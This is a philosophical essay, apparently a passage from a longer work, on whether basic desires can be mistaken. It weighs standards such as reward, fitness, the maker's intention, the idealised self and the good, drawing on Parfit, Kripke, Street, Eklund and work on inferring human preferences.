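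Many philosophers think this standard comes from the nature of desire. On a view known as the guise of the good, to want something is for it to appear good to you in some way. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, explains one argument for this view with a case from Warren Quinn. A man turns on every radio he sees. He doesn't enjoy it, feel discomfort when he can't, or think it achieves anything. His tendency to turn on radios gives him no apparent reason to do so. If turning the dial appeared pleasant to him, his behaviour would make sense, and it would be natural to say he wanted to do it.

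A common objection is that people sometimes want what they firmly believe is bad, such as another cigarette. The defender can answer that appearing good is different from being believed good. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length appear unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. The cigarette may likewise still appear good to someone who believes it is bad.

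McCormack's theory divides desires into two kinds, as some philosophers divide seeing from hallucinating. When someone on a long flight wants to stretch her aching legs, she is aware of something good, the relief. When Ruth wants to drink paint, she has an illusion of value. Gregory proposes instead that a desire is a belief that one has a reason to do something. He points out that desires respond to evidence. For example, someone may want a third cup of coffee, remember that it will make her feel sick, and stop wanting it. McCormack replies that the desire depended on her picture of how the coffee would make her feel, so changing that picture could also change how good the coffee appeared to her.

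On either theory a basic desire can be mistaken, but the theories differ over whether keeping such a desire is irrational. Someone who keeps a belief against the evidence is being irrational, while someone who still sees the lines as unequal is not. So if McCormack is right, a person could have a mistaken desire all her life without reasoning badly.

Neither theory, however, specifies what is good. If Ana's desire for children and Bea's desire for mountains are both appearances of value, we need another way to find out whether either is an illusion.

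### Is favouring one's own an illusion?

Suppose Ana and a stranger hold the last two tickets in a raffle for a holiday. They would enjoy the holiday equally and deserve it equally. Ana wants to win, and her winning would be good, so her desire is correct. But she also prefers her own win to the stranger's, although neither outcome is better than the other. The stranger has the opposite preference. If a preference is correct only when the preferred outcome really is better, both preferences are wrong.

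Hazlett (2018), in *The guise of the good and the problem of partiality*, discusses the general problem that people's special concern for themselves does not correspond to what is good absolutely, that is, good from no one's point of view in particular. He rejects three attempts to solve it and concludes that partial attitudes of this kind are a form of illusion.

The standard could be amended so that a desire is correct if its object is good for the person who has it, and it would still have the same unconvincing result as the fitness standard. Ana would be right to want to win, but she would be wrong to want to give a kidney to a stranger if this did her no good.

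Another amendment is to say that an outcome can be better relative to one person and worse relative to another. Ana's winning is better relative to Ana, and the other ticket holder's winning is better relative to that person, so both are correct to prefer their own win. This also allows Ana to favour her children or her friends. But if an outcome is better relative to Ana because she cares about it more, her preference makes itself correct and could never be mistaken. If it is better because of something else, such as her being someone's mother, the amendment needs an account of which relationships count and by how much.

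If Hazlett is right, much ordinary disagreement comes from error. Parents care more about their own children than about other people's, and most people would be more upset to lose their own job than to hear that a stranger had lost one. Carlsmith's two egoists, who compete for the last piece of cake, would both be mistaken. These differences would disappear if everyone recognized the illusion and it stopped influencing them. This is what we would expect from the argument from similarity, except that here everyone makes the same error of ranking themselves first.

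One problem with this view is that it implies a father who loved his own daughter no more than any other child would be seeing more clearly than the rest of us, while most people would think something was wrong with him. Hazlett's defenders can reply that a parent's love may be inaccurate but still good. Children need someone who puts them first, so the world may go better if parents cannot see their children impartially.

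### Seeing different goods

Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, argues that people can want different things without anyone being mistaken, even if value does not depend on what anyone wants. She imagines several people entering a professor's study. The caretaker sees a banana skin in the paper bin, a botanist sees rare orchids on the windowsill, and a detective sees a possible crime scene. They notice different things because they know about different things, and everything they notice is really there.

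Kirwin thinks that people have similar kinds of expertise about value. One person can hear what is good in Beethoven and another what is good in the blues. She even applies this to ice cream. She thinks that peanut-butter-cup, her favourite flavour, is genuinely good, but that vanilla is too, so someone who prefers vanilla has made no error. A person who dislikes all ice cream is missing something but is not mistaken, just as a colour-blind person misses some colours without having a false view of them.

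On this account, Ana can see what is good about raising children and Bea can see what is good about climbing, but each may partly miss what the other sees. Ana's summer with her baby cousin could then have taught her something true, even though it was chance that she was there and Bea was not. Kirwin suggests that some forms of expertise may exclude others, so nobody could have them all.

Kirwin's evidence is how changes of taste feel. When she came to like Mark Rothko's paintings, she seemed to notice a depth that had always been in them. People may just overrate whatever they like now, but Kirwin answers that changes can also feel like losses. In her twenties she enjoyed difficult foreign films, and she now watches crime dramas, but she thinks she has lost an ability, not that the films were bad. This is a fair answer to the objection. It does not show that there was anything of value in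 the films, and Kirwin says she is not trying to prove that value is real.

Kirwin's account also works better for attraction than for priorities. She suggests that a parent has a special view of what is wonderful about her own child, which may explain why the parent sees so much in him. But the parent could accept that the boy next door is just as wonderful and still save her own son first, so Hazlett's problem remains. Kirwin allows that some questions about priorities have right answers, and that someone can be wrong to put personal loyalty before justice. If there is a right answer about whether children matter more than mountains, one of the twins could still have her priorities wrong.

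### Desires as representing what ought to be

Lauria thinks goodness is the wrong standard, because a desire can be mistaken even when its object is good. He bases this on capricious desires, the sort that lie behind a child's tantrum. Mary, newly rich, already has an excellent yacht and badly wants another. She can easily afford it, and owning it would be delightful. Kevin has played in the park for two hours and screams when his father says it is time to go home. Another hour would do no harm, and he would enjoy it. Lauria says things like the second yacht and the extra hour can be too good to be worth desiring.

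Lauria proposes that a desire is correct if and only if its object ought to be. A second yacht would be good, but it isn't true that Mary ought to have one, so her desire is incorrect. It also isn't true that she ought not to have one, which is why the fault seems mild. The theory also explains how changing a capricious desire can make it unobjectionable. Sally insists on a Korean restaurant when all her friends have agreed on an equally good pizzeria. Nobody would object if she wanted to go to some good restaurant, or to the Korean one next week. Lauria explains that the friends ought to eat somewhere nice, but not at that restaurant on that night.

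Lauria's theory has a harsher implication for the twins than he may intend. He says that when two things are equally good, neither in particular ought to be, so wanting only one of them is incorrect. Suppose a life with children and a life in the mountains are equally good. Ana and Bea should then each want one or the other, without minding which. By wanting only one of them, both would be capricious, like Sally. But Lauria allows that someone choosing between two equally nice sofas may want one of them without being capricious, and it seems strange to be stricter about a life than about a sofa.

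He could answer that what ought to be depends on the person's well-being, and that Ana would be miserable without children while Bea would not. That is plausible, but Ana would be miserable partly because she wants children so much, so her desire would help to make itself correct. Mary might then defend her desire for the yacht in the same way, by saying that she will be miserable without it.

### Desires as answerable to the person's own satisfaction

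Another rival view does not use the good as a standard. Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, argues that people find out what they value by imagining things and noticing which ones fill them with longing. By "goodness" he means the messages a society spreads about what its members should want. These include useful rules, such as not stealing, but also rules that mainly make children easier to manage. Many societies have told gay men that they should not be attracted to men. This seldom changed what the men wanted, and it left many of them ashamed or alone. On Wentworth's view, the men would be mistaken if they believed the message about themselves, but their desire would need no correction.

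The example is a strong objection to treating received opinion as the standard. It doesn't count against the good as philosophers such as Kirwin understand it, because they would say the societies were wrong about what is good.

Longing is also a doubtful guide. One reader commented that he firmly values helping sick friends but feels mildly annoyed at the thought of shopping for one and leaving the bags on the doorstep. Another asked about a sadist who gets great pleasure from torturing animals although everyone has taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth replied that the sadist might hold back for practical reasons, such as keeping his friends. He added that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do it. Like Street's view of Caligula, this position is consistent, and under it the animals' own interests have no bearing on what humans should do.

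### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit invented a stranger and less cruel character to test such theories. This man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone does. Given a choice between a slightly painful operation on Wednesday and an agonising one on Tuesday, he chooses Tuesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that Tuesday's operation will hurt far more and that he will be the one to feel it.

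Most people think the man is making a mistake. If the standard is the good, he is mistaken because agony is just as bad on a Tuesday as on any other day, so his preference doesn't match what is better. He is also mistaken by Lauria's standard, because it isn't true that he ought to have the worse operation.

An idealised-self theory has more trouble, because the man already has the relevant information. Brandt could hope that picturing Tuesday's pain often enough would cure him, but it might not. Smith can say that the man's desires would fit together better without the exception, since the only reason he can give for it is the name of the day. The man might answer that a rule with an exception is not a contradiction. If we build a dislike of arbitrary exceptions into his idealised self, we add something he does not value, which is the difficulty Carlsmith raised.

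Street replied by asking what the man is like on Tuesday. On one of her readings, which Richard Chappell describes in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets having scheduled the operation. His earlier selves are then effectively in conflict with his Tuesday self, because they try to make sure that it suffers. On the other reading, he does not mind the pain even while he feels it. It is then doubtful that he is in agony at all, because part of what makes a sensation agonising is that the person hates it. Street thinks that a man who was consistent in this way would be very odd but not mistaken.

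Street may be right about this man, but Parfit described a different one, who does mind the pain when Tuesday comes. His choice on Monday leaves him screaming on Tuesday. Street can reply that on Monday he has no more reason to care about this than Caligula has to care about his victims. Anyone who finds that answer unacceptable needs a standard that does not depend on what the man cares about on Monday.

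Such a standard would also apply to real cases. Many people put off the dentist, although they know that waiting will mean more pain, because they care less about pain next year than about pain tomorrow. If agony doesn't matter less because of the day of the week it falls on, it is not obvious that it matters less because it is further in the future. It is also not obvious that a child's pain matters more because the child is one's own, but most parents are far more confident that it does than they are of any theory that implies they are mistaken.

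## Does any standard have a better claim than the others?

The five standards disagree about Ana and Bea.

| Standard | Ana's desire | Bea's desire |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Mistaken if children bring her less reward than she expects | Mistaken if climbing brings her less reward than she expects |
| Fitness | Correct | Mistaken, unless she helps enough with Ana's children |
| Maker's intention | Mistaken, because her parents wanted a doctor | Mistaken, because her parents wanted a doctor |
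| Idealised self | Correct if it would survive informed reflection | Correct if it would survive informed reflection |
| The good | Correct if raising children is good | Correct if climbing is good |

The story includes enough facts to apply only two of the standards, fitness and the maker's intention, and they lead to different conclusions about Ana. Applying the other three requires facts that are harder to get, such as how rewarding Ana will find motherhood or what Bea would want after years of reflection.

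We can test each standard by asking whether it gives a definite answer, whether it is independent of the desire being judged, and whether the person with that desire has any reason to care about the standard.

| Standard | Definite answer? | Independent of the desire? | Reason to care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Only once we decide which rewards to discount | Partly, since having a goal can make reaching it rewarding | Often, though people refuse some rewards |
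| Fitness | Only once we choose a function and whose fitness counts | Yes | Only if she wants descendants |
| Maker's intention | Only if the makers agree and don't change their minds | Yes | Only if she has some other reason to do as they wish |
| Idealised self | Only once we choose a way of idealising her | Partly, since it starts from what she wants now | Usually |
| The good | Perhaps, but people disagree about what it is | Yes, unless what is good for her depends on what she wants | Yes, according to realists |

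None of the standards clearly passes all three tests. Fitness and the maker's intention are the most independent of what Bea wants, but she has the least reason to care about them. This is probably because a correction usually gives people a reason to change only if it appeals to something they care about, and a standard based on what they care about can't be wholly independent of their desires.

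If realists are right about the good, it is independent of Bea's desires and still gives her a reason to change them. But people who disagree about what is good have no agreed way to find out who is right. The tests are not neutral either, since someone who thinks God's intentions bind people whether or not they care about them would reject the third test.

### Why observation cannot choose the standard

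Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't find the right standard by watching people closely. They were studying how a machine might infer people's wants from their behaviour. An observer sees only a person's behaviour, which they treat as the product of a goal and a "planner" that turns the goal into actions and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes.

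Suppose that Bea can spend each Saturday climbing or visiting her niece, and that she always climbs. At least three accounts fit:

| Account of Bea | Value she puts on climbing | Value she puts on visiting | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants to climb | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher value |
| Perfectly anti-rational, wants not to climb | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower value |
| Has no goal | 0 | 0 | Climbs out of fixed habit |

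If she is rational, she has made no mistakes. If she is anti-rational, every Saturday has been a mistake. If she has no goal, she has nothing to be mistaken about. Watching her for longer would not help, because all three accounts still fit even if the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

Any goal fits Bea's behaviour if we pair it with the right planner. A defender of the fitness standard can say that she wants as many descendants as possible but is very bad at pursuing that goal. Her parents can say that she wants to be a doctor but repeatedly fails to go to medical school.

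Scientists normally prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could express it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything Bea would ever do has 1,000,000 instructions (the numbers here are invented). A complete account of her goal and planner also determines everything she would do, so it can't be much shorter. The account on which she has no goal is the first program with a few instructions added, perhaps 1,000,010 in all. A sensible account, on which she wants to climb and sometimes makes mistakes, has to specify each of her biases exactly, so it might need 1,200,000. Its exact opposite needs only two more minus signs, one for the goal and one for the planner.

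Simplicity therefore favours the account on which Bea wants nothing, and it can't distinguish the sensible account from its opposite. The point about opposites is nearly proven, provided the programming language is an ordinary one. The claim that sensible accounts are long is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing to how intricate human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include that difference.

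One objection is that people read each other's desires all the time. Ana can usually tell what Bea wants from what Bea does, and Bea will usually agree that Ana is right. *Is my result wrong?*, a later post about the result, accepts this and explains that evolution gave people much the same mental machinery for reading one another, so two observers of the same person reach similar conclusions. Their agreement does not show that they are right, since calculators with the same miswired key also agree. Nobody seriously thinks that Bea hates climbing and always does the opposite of what she wants, but we rule this out by making an assumption about people, not by anything that Bea does.

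More recent work shows how much we can learn once we make an assumption of this kind. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that if we know how someone is irrational, we can learn more about her goal from her mistakes than we would by assuming she was rational. If we know that Bea is very impatient, and she still trains for two years to climb one mountain, she must want to climb it a great deal. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values are less complicated than researchers suppose, because many of them follow from others. If Miriam gets a flu jab, we can infer that she values being vaccinated, and then follow a chain of reasons like Hume's. This may shorten the sensible account, but it would shorten the opposite account by the same amount. The method also assumes that Miriam chooses suitable means to her ends, which the anti-rational account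 denies.

Apparent error may also result from forcing someone to choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a person with several values that she can't combine into one ranking. If an experimenter makes her choose between options she can't compare, her answers may be inconsistent even though she has made no mistake. An observer who assumes she has a single ranking will take the inconsistency for irrationality.

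Readers of *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about inferring goals from behaviour, discussed "mistake models", which are assumptions about when people go wrong. One such model is that people can be mistaken in anything they do, but not in what they say about how they want their lives to go. The author thought there was a best model, though not necessarily one independent of our own judgement. A commenter doubted this and expected that we would always worry that we were mistaken by some standard we could not properly describe.

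Each of the five standards can serve as a mistake model. If we assume that people's real goal is fitness, we can work out which of their actions are errors, but we can't then cite those errors as evidence for the assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a model of roughly this kind, which treats human biases as sensible behaviour in our ancestors' environments. They object that it assumes human goals are much the same as evolution's, which they think is certainly false.

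### Kripke on dispositions to make mistakes

The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose Tom has never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks him for 68 + 57. He answers 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains that a sceptic might suggest Tom may always have meant "quus" by "plus", where quus is an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All his past sums fit both operations, and if he meant quus, the right answer is 5.

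Kripke argues that being disposed to answer 125 is not what makes Tom mean addition, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* gives the example of Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and so answers that 19 + 19 is 28. If she means whatever operation matches her answers, then 28 is correct and she can never get a sum wrong. The philosopher Henry Jackman explains that a disposition shows only what someone would have answered, not what she should have.

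Kripke applied the argument to machines in unpublished lectures. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner, 2012) sets out this argument, and *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012) gives a shorter account. If a calculator shows 5 for 68 + 57, it could be a faulty adding machine or a working quus machine, depending on which program it is supposed to run. Some of Feser's readers objected that an engineer could inspect the wiring, but that would show only what the calculator will do, not what it ought to do. Another reader mentioned a pocket calculator that displays "Error" when a sum is too large. It might be failing to add or doing exactly what its designers wanted.

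So the comparison between people and calculators already depends on a standard from outside the calculator. Feser considers where such a standard could come from for the brain. A programmer could tell us what a machine is for, but that only confirms that the answer is not in the machine. If God were the programmer, Feser thinks, the meaning of people's thoughts would be in God's mind, not theirs. Natural selection would not settle the standard either, because for any program it might have given people, another would have served survival equally well.

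Using Bea's idealised self as the standard raises the same difficulty, because what she would want after reflecting is also a disposition, and she may be disposed to reflect badly.

Kripke responded, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we say someone means addition if her answers agree with the community's often enough. He was not writing about desires, and community agreement would be a poor standard for them. If most women wanted children, it would make Bea's desire mistaken simply for being unusual. Philosophers still dispute whether some fact about Tom settles what he means, but even those who think one does must allow that Smith, who is disposed to answer 28, is wrong.

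### Does the outer process have authority over the inner one?

Evolution may have the best claim, because it shaped the brain's rewards, which in turn shape what people want. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the American essayist Gwern describes many systems with this nested form. A company can judge its staff by any internal measure, such as the number of daily users, but it will go bankrupt if it never makes a profit. Bankruptcy is a slow and crude test because it gives a single result for millions of decisions, without showing which of them were bad. The internal measure gives quick and detailed guidance but can be badly wrong. A slow, crude outer process can therefore keep a fast, detailed inner one from going too far wrong.

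Google DeepMind used this method in 2018 to train software agents to play capture the flag. During each game, the agents learned from points, which came often. But an agent could collect points while its team lost, so an outer process compared the results of whole matches. It replaced the weaker agents with altered copies of the stronger ones and adjusted how much each kind of point was worth to them.

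The outer process does not have authority just because it came first. The members of a football club founded to keep young men out of the pub are not making a mistake if they now simply love football. If coming first were enough, whatever preceded natural selection would have more authority than natural selection.

Its power to correct the inner process is a better reason, as Gwern's discussion of pain shows. Paul Brand, a doctor who treated leprosy, spent years developing gloves and socks to warn patients who could not feel pain. The patients ignored the warnings. When he added electric shocks, they switched the system off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it on again. Ordinary pain protects people partly because they can't switch it off. Pain should have some authority over Bea's plans, since if she climbs on a broken ankle she may never climb again.

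But pain has this authority because Bea wants a working ankle. Chronic pain is just as hard to ignore, but people treat it as a fault because it no longer protects anything. Likewise, winning was the right test for the software agents because their designers wanted them to win. A charity that spends its last pound on curing a disease has not failed, even though it no longer exists. Whether an outer process corrects the inner one or interferes with it depends on what we want from the whole system.

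Evolution also doesn't correct Bea the way pain does. If she has no children, fewer people in later generations will carry her genes, but this doesn't change her mind or teach her anything. Gwern notes that evolution "plays no role at 'runtime'", meaning while a person is alive and learning. Learning within a lifetime has no obvious target either. A commenter on *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, an essay on how evolution produced human values, asked what would define the intended goal of an individual's learning. We can answer "reward" only if we have already chosen the reward standard.

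### Is error always relative to a standard?

Perhaps no standard has a better claim than the rest. Bea's desire would then be mistaken by the standard of fitness and correct by her own informed judgement, and there would be no further fact about whether it is mistaken. Jadagul, a commenter on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, similarly thought the word "better" was meaningless unless it meant better at something or for something.

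This view avoids contradictions and leaves plenty of room for error, because once we name a standard, whether a desire meets it is often a matter of fact. But the view seems to make all standards equal, including silly ones, such as a standard that counts a desire as mistaken if the name of its object begins with the letter B. A relativist can answer that nobody cares about that standard. This is a good answer, but it suggests that a standard has a claim on someone only if she cares about it.

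### Do a person's own commitments select the standard?

Street develops this idea. In her view, value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. If Bea is committed to keeping her promises and has promised to be with Ana when the baby is born, her desire to be in the Himalayas that week conflicts with something she values. She can recognise this as a mistake without appealing to evolution or her parents.

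The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard defended a related view in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argued that people's reasons come from their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as mother, friend or climber. She also thought that anyone who values anything must value her own humanity, and then, to be consistent, the humanity of others. If she is right, Gibbard's Caligula, who wants above all to make people suffer, is mistaken by his own standards. Street denies that valuing something is enough to commit a person to anything so definite. Street claims less, so her view is easier to defend, but it can't show that Caligula is mistaken.

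This answer best meets the test of whether the person has reason to care, since it starts from what she cares about. Her other commitments can also check a single desire, although nothing checks all her commitments at once. Different people may have different standards. A devout woman may be committed to wanting what God intends, and that commitment makes the maker's intention her standard. If the twins have different commitments, each may be right to judge herself by a different standard, and the difference between them is no evidence of error.

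Commitments also depend on chance. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013) observes that a person's ethical views come from genes, culture and experience, and would have been different if she had developed differently. It concludes that each of us may decide whether to move towards other people's views because of this or keep our own. If Bea's commitments determine her standard, they also determine how she should make this decision, so a stubborn person would be right to stay stubborn. Many people would want a way to show that the stubborn person is wrong.

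### Is the good privileged whatever anyone cares about?

A realist can say that the good has authority over Caligula even though he doesn't care about it. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, explains why it is hard to say what this authority consists in. Suppose people in one town use "ought" for whatever prevents suffering, while people in another use "ought*", which guides their actions in just the same way but applies to whatever protects honour. When a man is insulted, he ought to walk away and he ought* to fight. Both statements are true, and may be true whatever anyone thinks, so neither town is wrong about the facts.

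The first town can say that people ought to do what they ought to do, and the second can say that they ought* to do what they ought* to do. The first town might call its own concept privileged. If that means people ought to use the concept, the second town can reply that its own concept is privileged*, meaning that people ought* to use it. If "privileged" instead refers to some ordinary fact, such as that more people use the concept, that doesn't settle which concept should guide anyone. Eklund borrows the phrase "alarming symmetry" for this situation.

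One response is to deny that the two towns could exist as described. On this theory, any word that guides action the way "ought" does must refer to the same thing as "ought", so the towns disagree about one subject and at least one of them is wrong. Eklund replies that on leading theories of reference, what a word refers to also depends on what causes people to use it or which descriptions they connect with it. Even if the first theory were true, some community might have a system of concepts with no counterpart to ours. He is tempted by the view that there is no further question about which concept is privileged.

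The symmetry is a weaker objection than it first appears. Jadagul pointed out that nobody could persuade a mind that preferred complicated explanations to accept Occam's razor. Few people give up Occam's razor for that reason, and a realist may say we needn't give up the belief that agony is bad for that reason either. This reply shows that a standard can be right even if we can't justify it to someone who rejects it. But it gives us no way to tell whether a particular standard is right, and the second town could use it to defend honour.

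### Desires that are mistaken by every standard

A more cautious answer is to call a desire mistaken only if it is mistaken by all five standards. An addict's craving looks like the best candidate. It may predict far more reward than the drug brings, reduce his chances of having and raising children, and horrify his parents. He may wish on reflection to be rid of it, and it may do nobody any good.

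Many real addictions are less clear. Smoking usually kills people after they have had their children, so a craving for cigarettes may reduce fitness only slightly. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a willing addict, who is glad to have his craving and would want it back if it faded. His idealised self might not reject the craving. Gwern quotes the researcher Brian Tomasik's example of people who become addicted to the endorphins their bodies release when they hurt themselves. If self-harm brings such a person the reward she expects, her desire for it is accurate by the reward standard, although almost everyone would call it a mistake.

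Requiring agreement also makes the answer depend on which standards we include. Adding a standard can shorten the list of mistaken desires but never lengthen it. If we added the standard that no basic desire is ever mistaken, the list would contain no basic desires. We need a reason to leave that standard out, so we still have to judge between standards.

The five standards are also not independent of each other. Evolution shaped both our rewards and what parents tend to want for their children, and an idealised self starts from desires that we learned through rewards. If a craving is bad by four of the standards, this is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Agreement is still useful in practice, because an addict who is failing by every standard he might accept doesn't need to know which one is right before he looks for help.

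### Yudkowsky's reply about "frooter"

In the same discussion, Jadagul also worried that there are infinitely many consistent sets of beliefs and goals, and that anyone who held a different one would think of it exactly as Jadagul thinks of Jadagul's own. Yudkowsky replied that they would instead think, correctly, that their system was "frooter", a word he made up for a quality different from being better.

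For the paperclip maximiser, a "frooter" plan might be one that produces more paperclips. It can correctly judge that melting down an ambulance is frooter than driving a sick child to hospital, and we can correctly judge that driving the child to hospital is better. Similarly, someone who arranges books by height has no reason to doubt the order just because someone else arranges them by weight. Yudkowsky's reply therefore rebuts the argument that no standard can be right because everyone prefers their own.

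It does not break the symmetry Eklund describes. The maximiser could answer that we call our plan "better", which is not the same as "frooter". Yudkowsky accepts this, because he never claimed that any fact about the universe favours one standard over the other.

His reply also doesn't support the view that differing values come from error. If Ana and Bea mean different things by "a better life", Bea may be right that her life is frooter, and Ana has nothing to correct. Yudkowsky doubted that humans often differ this much. But Jadagul, whose highest goal was Jadagul's own happiness, reported several long conversations that ended with both sides concluding that their starting points were too different for a sensible moral discussion. If they were right, the others could still call Jadagul selfish but not mistaken, just as Hume could condemn Nero without being able to correct him.
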